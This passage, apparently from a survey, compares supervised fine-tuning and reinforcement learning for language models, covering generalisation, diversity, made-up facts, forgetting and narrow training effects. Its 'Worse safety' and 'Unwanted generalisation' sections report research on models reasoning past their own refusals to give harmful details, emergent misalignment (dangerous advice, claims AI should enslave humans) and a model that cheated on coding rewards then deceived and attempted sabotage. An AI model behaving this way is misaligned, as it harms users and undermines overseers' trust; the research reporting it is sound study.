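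RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, but its score did not always drop less on unfamiliar inputs. Scores for all three methods fell by about the same amount when the test moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and again when it moved to AlpacaEval. RLHF had a clearly smaller drop only on the requests with several steps. Direct comparisons between the models' responses favoured RLHF slightly more, with its win rate against SFT about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar requests.

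Best-of-16 also beat SFT on both tasks, and it beat RLHF on summaries. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning. The reward model for summaries generalised well to a different subject. It predicted people's choices correctly 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% of the time for news articles, on which the human judges also agreed less with each other.

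As with InstructGPT, the comparison measures the value of adding preference data to demonstrations, because the reward model for summaries learned from about 64,000 human comparisons that the SFT model never used.

### Output diversity

RLHF scored higher but produced less varied output. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. RLHF's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The models hardly differed in how much their summaries contradicted one another.

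RLHF also produced slightly less varied text across different posts. Best-of-16 was at least as varied as SFT on the measures of wording and meaning, so the reward model alone cannot explain this drop. Kirk and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to write in one style whatever the input.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, both the quality and the variety of the summaries fell, although a stronger penalty should in theory preserve variety by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model.

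These results cover only summarisation. In initial tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suggest that their measures work best on short texts, and RLHF models also tend to write longer responses, which makes the comparison harder. They suggest SFT may be better for uses that need many different outputs, such as generating stories or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

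### One rule in training, another in the test

The title of a January 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, set off the wider dispute. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game and a navigation task, with an automatic check as the reward.

In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states the rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 is a solution under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

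In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. During training, it had to give its turns as compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast". In the test, the prompt required relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using about the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results under the new rules. Card game scores are the percentage of games solved, and navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

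| Task under the new rule | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The starting model could already use relative directions in the text version, and further SFT destroyed this ability. Every SFT example had the same rule and list of permitted actions, so the model could fit the training data perfectly without using the part of the prompt that stated them.

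The reinforcement learning copy also trained on only one rule, and it improved. This is good evidence that narrow training data harms reinforcement learning less easily than supervised fine-tuning. We can't infer much from the experiment about instruction tuning, because that method is designed to train on varied instructions.

The fall to 1.3% probably also exaggerates the damage. The command for moving forward is the same under both rules, so a model that still used compass directions should get many steps right. But an attempt ends after two wrong answers at one step, and the sample routes begin with a turn. The model may have failed at the first turn and never reached the steps it could have got right.

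Reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game, and the gain depended on how many tries the model had. During training and testing, the model could see a message from the checker and try again. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one try and by 5.99 points with ten.

The SFT examples in the main experiments contained no such retries, so Chu and colleagues added wrong answers and the checker's messages to the SFT data for the card game. Performance under the new rule still got worse, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not the data. That conclusion goes too far, because the added data still contained only one rule.

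They also tested changes in appearance, which did not require the model to read a new rule. After training on black cards, the starting model solved 23.6% of games with red cards. Reinforcement learning raised this to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Applying a fixed rule cannot explain this difference. However, SFT also did badly on familiar images of cards, where no setting the researchers tried got it far beyond 30%. The problem may therefore lie in how SFT learned this task, not only in how it generalised.

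### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined the claim on more realistic tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects. For SFT, they used reasoning traces generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model when an automatic check found its final answer correct.

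| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

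SFT on mathematics transferred well to science and planning, so it did more than memorise. But it harmed coding and instruction following, whereas reinforcement learning improved or preserved them. The SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no judgements. That is far below guessing, probably because the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form.

In one example, Huan and colleagues gave the models a request unrelated to their training, which was to write an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. The base model would have ranked 14 tokens differently in the reinforcement learning model's output and 158 in the SFT model's. The 158 included many repetitions of "Wait" and words such as "Hmm" and "Alternatively", as if the SFT model were working through a mathematics problem.

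The researchers also measured KL divergence from the base model. On IFEval, it was 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.283 for an SFT model trained on shorter solutions. The smaller divergence could explain why reinforcement learning preserved other abilities, but this is only a correlation.

The comparison changes both the loss and the training text, because the SFT model imitated another model's text while the reinforcement learning model trained on its own. The results therefore cannot show whether the SFT loss or the unfamiliar text caused the harm. The researchers' survey of more than 20 published reasoning models has the same problem. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually transferred better, but the models also differed in their data.

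### Varied prompts and reasoning traces

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied why SFT fails when a rule changes. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. An automatic check again provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

They suspected that SFT models learn to ignore any part of the prompt that never changes. To test this, they took Qwen2.5-7B, trained by SFT on Sokoban with the original move names, and gave it a prompt that renamed the four moves as numbers. The model succeeded 93% of the time when the scoring program accepted only the original names, but never when it accepted only the numbers. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions about how to answer.

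The researchers then varied the prompts during SFT. In Sokoban, they gave the four moves new random names in every example and stated the names in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the picture cards. They also tried training on reasoning traces instead of answers alone. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J, Q and K = 7 | Cards, J, Q and K = 11, 12 and 13 |
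|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 25% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 92% | 9% | 70% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 73% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT on traces, varied prompts | 97% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 10% | 87% | 80% |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem of renamed moves, but they barely helped with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had tested (last column). Under that rule, the model has to read the new values and also calculate with numbers above 10, which were missing from the training data. Reasoning traces helped much more there. A fixed prompt therefore explains only part of the original failure in the card game.

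The strongest SFT results also depended on reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with reinforcement learning, had it write the reasoning traces, and kept only the correct ones. The SFT models could therefore imitate successful strategies that reinforcement learning had already strengthened in Qwen3-8B.

The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% for SFT on traces. A stronger baseline might also have generalised better. For every method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests themselves, so all the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

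### Longer training on reasoning traces

SFT may also have transferred poorly because researchers stopped it too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B. Most of their experiments involved no reinforcement learning. They used an automatic check only to select traces with correct answers.

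After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base had made large gains in mathematics but small gains or losses elsewhere, much as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. When Ren and colleagues continued training for eight epochs, scores on several other tests, including coding, science and instruction following, first dipped, then recovered and rose above those of the base model.

Responses grew much longer as accuracy fell, with models often exploring one unproductive path after another, and became shorter as accuracy recovered. The models seem to have copied the appearance of long reasoning before they learned to use it well.

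The next table shows how different training data affect Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs. The data without traces contain the same mathematics problems and final explanations, but not the exploratory reasoning before the explanations. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics with traces | Mathematics without traces | Countdown with traces |
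|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

Countdown teaches almost no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic and nothing about coding or science, but its traces contain many examples of trying an approach, checking it and going back. The gains suggest that the model learned to apply these habits to other problems, although its IFEval score fell.

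Recovery also depended on the model and the data. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. InternLM2.5-20B still scored below its base version on IFEval after eight epochs. When Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with short human solutions of uneven quality, Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 and did not recover. Longer training can therefore remove one cause of poor transfer but cannot make up for bad data.

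#### Worse safety

Training on traces also made the three main models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase was much smaller after training on the same mathematics without traces, so most of it seems to come from the reasoning in the traces.

The base models often answered such requests with a brief refusal. After training on traces, a model might begin with a warning, then reason that the request could be for educational purposes, and finally give harmful details. The researchers found this sort of excuse in 67.3% of responses from models trained with traces, 31.0% from models trained without them, and 6.3% from the base model. They suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusal.

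#### A direct comparison

Ren and colleagues also briefly compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on five mathematics and reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. SFT had an advantage because its training traces came from a larger model. The researchers also did not match the total computation, and they warn that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

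### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on many more responses than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, with an automatic check as the reward, whereas their first SFT datasets had only one correct response for each problem they covered.

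They then built SFT datasets with as many responses as reinforcement learning had used. The responses came from the model they had trained with reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen3-14B, or both. The table gives average scores on 12 tests of reasoning outside mathematics. The base model scored 33.8, and reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8.

| Source of SFT responses | About 15,000 pairs | About 138,000 pairs |
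|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained with reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger dataset, SFT on the reinforcement learning model's responses matched reinforcement learning. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning, but each average had a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the researchers trained each model only once. In the same experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50, which scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for reinforcement learning. These results are stronger evidence that the two methods perform equally well than that SFT performs better.

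The successful SFT datasets in this experiment came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. With the same number of responses from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT gained only 2.9 points over the base model, compared with 10 for reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT can therefore transfer good generalisation from one model to another, but in this experiment reinforcement learning had to produce it first.

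#### Wrong answers and rare methods

About 40,000 of the 138,000 responses had correct final answers. The rest were failed attempts, which SFT trained the model to imitate in the same way as the correct ones. Adding them improved generalisation, perhaps because much of their reasoning was sound. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade a sample, and the models judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 failed attempts with new correct responses left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

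More responses also cover more ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each response and found 138, many of them rare. A model they trained on data without the rare methods used those methods in 40 correct responses on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 108 for a model trained on all the methods. So rare methods in the training data affect how the model reasons, but the experiment does not show how much of the overall improvement they explain.

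Training once on the full set of responses gave better results than training several times on fewer, so the number of distinct responses mattered more than the amount of computation. Ren and colleagues found the reverse when they fixed the number of updates. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. The type of response may explain the conflict. Long traces from a larger model are hard for a base model to fit, so repetition may help. It may help less with responses from a trained version of the same model, because these are already close to what the base model would write.

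#### The form of the answers

Part of the gap with the smaller datasets probably came from badly formed answers. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on the smaller set of Qwen3-14B responses scored 1.1%, while the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for more than 70% of reinforcement learning's average lead over SFT on either of the two unmixed small datasets. Failing to give an answer in the expected form is a problem for users, but it is different from being unable to reason about a new subject.

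### Which findings apply to RLHF?

If one part of the prompt never changes during SFT, the model can learn to ignore it. Developers can prevent this by varying that part. The problem comes from SFT itself, so it can occur whatever the reward. But fixed prompts cannot explain the advantage of RLHF that Kirk and colleagues found, because their instruction-following models had already trained on varied requests.

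The large gaps in the navigation task are poor evidence that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, because each step in that task had a correct action that a program could check. RLHF instead relies on a reward model, which only estimates which response people would prefer.

Matching the number of responses might also help SFT catch up with RLHF, but Hou and colleagues did not test this. An SFT model trained on an RLHF model's outputs could learn the behaviour people prefer, along with any habits the reward model wrongly rewards. For mathematics problems, an automatic check can at least sort the responses by whether the final answer is right.

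The loss of diversity may differ when the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model. A reward model can score one style of summary higher than another, whereas a simple check gives every correct answer the same reward. Reinforcement learning with such a check can still reduce diversity, as it did with the two right answers to the *Middlemarch* question.

### SFT before reinforcement learning

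To test whether the usual SFT stage was needed first, Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base Llama model in the card game. Every run failed because the model wrote long, disorganised responses. The checker could not extract answers from these, so the model had no useful reward to learn from.

Lin and colleagues had the same difficulty and solved it with only ten steps of SFT on reasoning traces. But Huan and colleagues successfully applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. The need for SFT thus depends on whether the base model already produces answers that the checker can parse and that are sometimes correct.

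Too much SFT can also leave a model unable to generalise even after reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a navigation model that had trained for so long on compass directions that it got fewer than 1% of steps right when the rule called for relative directions. Reinforcement learning did not restore its ability to use them. This is unsurprising because the training still used compass directions, and a model that always gives them gets no extra reward for reading the list of permitted actions.

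Reinforcement learning may be able to reverse less severe damage. Hou and colleagues cite research in which it recovered abilities that a model had lost during SFT. They also cite a study which found that high scores after SFT can be a poor guide to how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to use both methods therefore has reason to try reinforcement learning from several SFT checkpoints, not just the one with the best score.

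## What can go wrong when a model imitates demonstrations?

A model that imitates demonstrations can learn to make up facts, adopt a style without the ability behind it, lose skills it already had, or behave badly on requests unrelated to its training. In experiments, researchers have reduced each of these problems by changing the data while keeping the supervised loss, so the data are usually the more direct cause. The loss contributes because it measures only how closely the model matches the demonstration, not what the model knows or how its behaviour changes on other prompts.

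### Made-up facts

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT can teach a model to make up facts even when every demonstration is true. In one of his examples, reported by The Decoder, the training data pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model learned the title in pretraining, this example trains it to state facts it has learned, but if not, the example trains it to answer confidently without having learned the answer. The person who writes the demonstration usually cannot tell whether the model has learned the fact.

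Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Demonstrators act on information the model may lack, and the model learns to act as if it had that information. Suppose a demonstrator always states people's birthplaces correctly, and for one person the model considers Paris 60% likely and Lyon 40% likely. The loss is lowest if the model answers "Paris" 60% of the time, "Lyon" 40% of the time and "I'm not sure" never, because the demonstrator never wrote that. These probabilities are reasonable, but a user sees only one answer, stated as fact.

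Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, concludes from Schulman's argument that models need reinforcement learning to answer factual questions truthfully. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they should score low in the long run. Whether this discourages guessing depends on how wrong answers and "I don't know" are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model was poorly suited to this, because it predicted which of two answers people would prefer but not how much more correct the preferred answer was.

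A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows SFT models making up information less often than RLHF models. Those figures come from tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the model does not have to recall facts, so they do not directly test Schulman's argument.

#### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question using ten different few-shot prompts, collected 170 answers to each question, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model gave answers such as Louisiana and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

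The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, accuracy then fell from 43.0% to 38.8% by epoch 50. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline.

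Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should cause a drop of about 4 points, which is close to the actual decline. The effect was smaller but still present for types of question that were not in training. Learning unfamiliar facts about where places are could therefore cause errors about who founded a company.

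The model even began to make mistakes on facts that it had recalled reliably before. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always got right, compared with 98.4% after the same training on reliably recalled facts. However, the best training set consisted of facts that the base model recalled with some prompts but not others. The model apparently learned from these to retrieve facts that it had recalled less reliably.

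These results fit Schulman's explanation, but they do not show that the model learned a habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. Some errors could therefore be newly learned answers given to unrelated questions. Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers, which could have either cause.

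#### Demonstrations that admit ignorance

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table compares the two versions at their best checkpoints. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results.

| Target for the unknown half | Questions answered | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
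| The true answer | 100% | 43% | 57% |
| "I don't know" | 59% | 36% | 22% |

The new targets removed more than half of the wrong answers but also reduced right answers by 7 points. They also prevented the decline with longer training, as accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%. Schulman had argued that demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it needs reinforcement learning to know when to express it. This experiment suggests that demonstrations can partly teach a model when to do so, if someone first tests what it knows.

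Since both versions used the same loss, the harm came from a mismatch between the data and the model's knowledge. The loss does not show this mismatch, and a dataset that suits one base model may not suit another. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta accounted for this when tuning Llama 3 by choosing examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. Their own experiment covered one model and short answers, and the damage appeared in runs much longer than the two or three epochs common in instruction tuning.

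### Style without ability

Schulman also predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would make up facts more often. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined such models by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

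Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the models did no better than their base models, and more training data did not help. The next table shows what the models had learned instead. Its last column compares ChatGPT's answer to each request with a second answer sampled from ChatGPT.

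| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both ChatGPT and the imitation model begin with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, while the imitation model's is entirely wrong. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss this difference in accuracy, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers' ratings.

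Gudibande and colleagues got better results with narrower data. They had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test, then trained LLaMA on those alone.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the same test. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so answer format may explain part of each change. A model trained on conversations may lose points for writing a paragraph, while a model trained on short answers has practised the right format. Still, both models were trained with the same loss function, so the poor result with varied conversations was not an inevitable effect of imitation.

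The loss makes style easier to learn than facts. In a 200-token answer, the crucial fact may take up three tokens, and the loss weights them the same as the rest. RLHF may not correct this. If crowdworkers prefer confident, well-organised answers that are wrong, a reward model fitted to their choices will reward those answers too.

#### Why reasoning traces worked better

Later distillation did transfer ability. For example, in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT on a larger model's mathematics traces greatly improved the student model in mathematics and also helped it in science. Several conditions had changed since 2023.

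The base models were better. Gudibande and colleagues had found that using a larger base model improved results far more than adding ChatGPT data, and they expected imitation to work when the base model was already strong. The training data were also more focused and much more plentiful. SFT for Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 300 times as many tokens as the largest run by Gudibande and colleagues, and a large share of them covered subjects such as mathematics and coding.

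The demonstrations had changed too. A ChatGPT answer from 2023 often gave a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it. A student model can reuse the methods in a reasoning trace on new problems, but it can't work out a fact such as the name of a film it has never read about. Ren, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of traces in their 2026 experiments on longer training, where mathematics solutions with traces improved coding far more than solutions to the same problems without them.

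A model trained on traces can still learn to copy only their surface features, as models did early in those experiments. Yu and colleagues describe methods that leave out problems too hard for the student model and focus on moderately difficult ones.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how their performance changed on several others, including mathematics and safety tests. They used correct responses from the larger Llama 3.3 70B for SFT, and GRPO with an automatic check as the reward for reinforcement learning. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the trained task and "drop" is the average loss on the others, both in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement.

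| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, precise instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

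Models trained with SFT learned to follow precise instructions better than those trained with reinforcement learning, but they forgot more in every comparison. Lowering the learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the improvement in instruction following, and training for more epochs did not recover the lost improvement.

#### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They attribute it to how far each method moves the model. A task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model because it only reweights responses that the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards the demonstrations, even if they are far from its original responses.

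In the *Middlemarch* example, the original model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the two right answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The closest policy that is always right keeps B three times as likely as C, and its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If every demonstration is C, SFT approaches a policy that always answers C, which is also always right but has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest policy that is always right.

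They tested this with a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. How much its parameters changed was a much poorer predictor. For language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

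The digit task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. The supervised loss therefore does not necessarily cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

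#### Fresh samples from the model

Chen and colleagues also attribute the difference in forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed how much most models forgot, and a simpler reinforcement learning method that doesn't compare responses as GRPO does learned less but forgot about as little. The direction of the KL divergence can't explain the difference alone, because in their simulations SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when the model's distribution had one peak and more when it had two.

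The two teams disagree about whether KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that it did not always do so in their experiments. One of their results is also hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. They generated responses from the original model, kept only the correct ones, and used these for SFT. In theory, these responses represent the always-correct policy closest to the original model, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample draws the model towards the exact wording of those responses.

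Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by having the model generate new responses at the start of each epoch. For two sizes of Qwen 2.5, this version of SFT matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting. It takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't generate new responses at every step.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave out the KL penalty. If Chen and colleagues are right about the penalty, training these models on their own responses may still protect them.

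#### Rewritten demonstrations

Sampling new solutions from the model is little use if it never solves the problem. Yu and colleagues describe some methods from 2025 and 2026 that address this by combining the model's own correct solutions with its correct rewrites of reference solutions. In another method, SPOT, a stronger model makes the smallest possible corrections to the student model's attempt. Training then reinforces the corrected steps and penalises the errors.

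A rewritten answer is only partly on-policy, because the model was given the solution when it wrote the answer and would not have produced it from the problem alone. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that rewriting the data once, before training, may not be enough.

### Unwanted generalisation

The generalisation that makes instruction tuning useful can also spread harmful behaviour beyond the training tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

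The controls suggest that the harm came from what the flawed code implied about its author, an assistant deceiving a user who wanted help. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so learning to write insecure code does not by itself explain the harm.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that models with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harm. This distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak, and from the greater compliance with harmful requests that can follow training on reasoning traces. Later researchers produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible,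 was enough to produce the effect.

#### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and the training data make one kind more likely. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance of imitating a helpful assistant, who writes insecure code in 1% of answers, and a 1% chance of imitating a malicious one, who does so in 90%. After one insecure answer in the training data, Bayes' rule raises the chance of the malicious assistant to 48%, and that assistant would also give bad medical advice. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would write it, so the example would barely change these chances. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but the explanation accounts for the control with the security class.

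Evidence from models' internal activations is consistent with this account. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found internal features associated with misaligned characters that became more active after such training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The original model's activations on a test question also helped predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be, so the misalignment depends partly on tendencies the model had before fine-tuning.

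Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules to look for a run that learned the narrow task without the broad misalignment. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites other researchers who used a KL penalty to find changes that avoid broad misalignment. A narrow solution may therefore exist, but the supervised loss alone does not favour it.

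#### Reinforcement learning can do the same

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment, so the supervised loss is not essential. In 2025, OpenAI researchers produced this misalignment in a reasoning model by rewarding bad answers in a narrow area. Anthropic researchers then reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to deceive and attempt sabotage in other settings. In both cases training reinforced bad behaviour, as fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' demonstrations did.

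Rewarding good behaviour can also have unwanted effects if earlier SFT linked that behaviour to something else. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which SFT taught Gemma 3 1B to play two characters answering multiple-choice questions labelled either A or B. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. After SFT, the model played each character about half the time.

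They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, although only the labels differed. The set-up is artificial, and the unwanted behaviour is refusal, not malice. But the reward was correct throughout, and a developer who tested only questions labelled A would have seen accuracy improve and missed the fall on questions labelled B.

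## Why did open projects choose supervised training?

In 2023, most open projects used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it was cheap and demonstrations were far easier to get than human preference data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also required much more hardware, and open attempts at it gave uneven results. Leaving out feedback probably hurt these projects less than InstructGPT's lead over SFT suggests, since many of them imitated models that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. Cheaper ways of learning from feedback later led open projects to adopt reinforcement learning, but good tools and data for it are still scarce.

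### The developers' reasons

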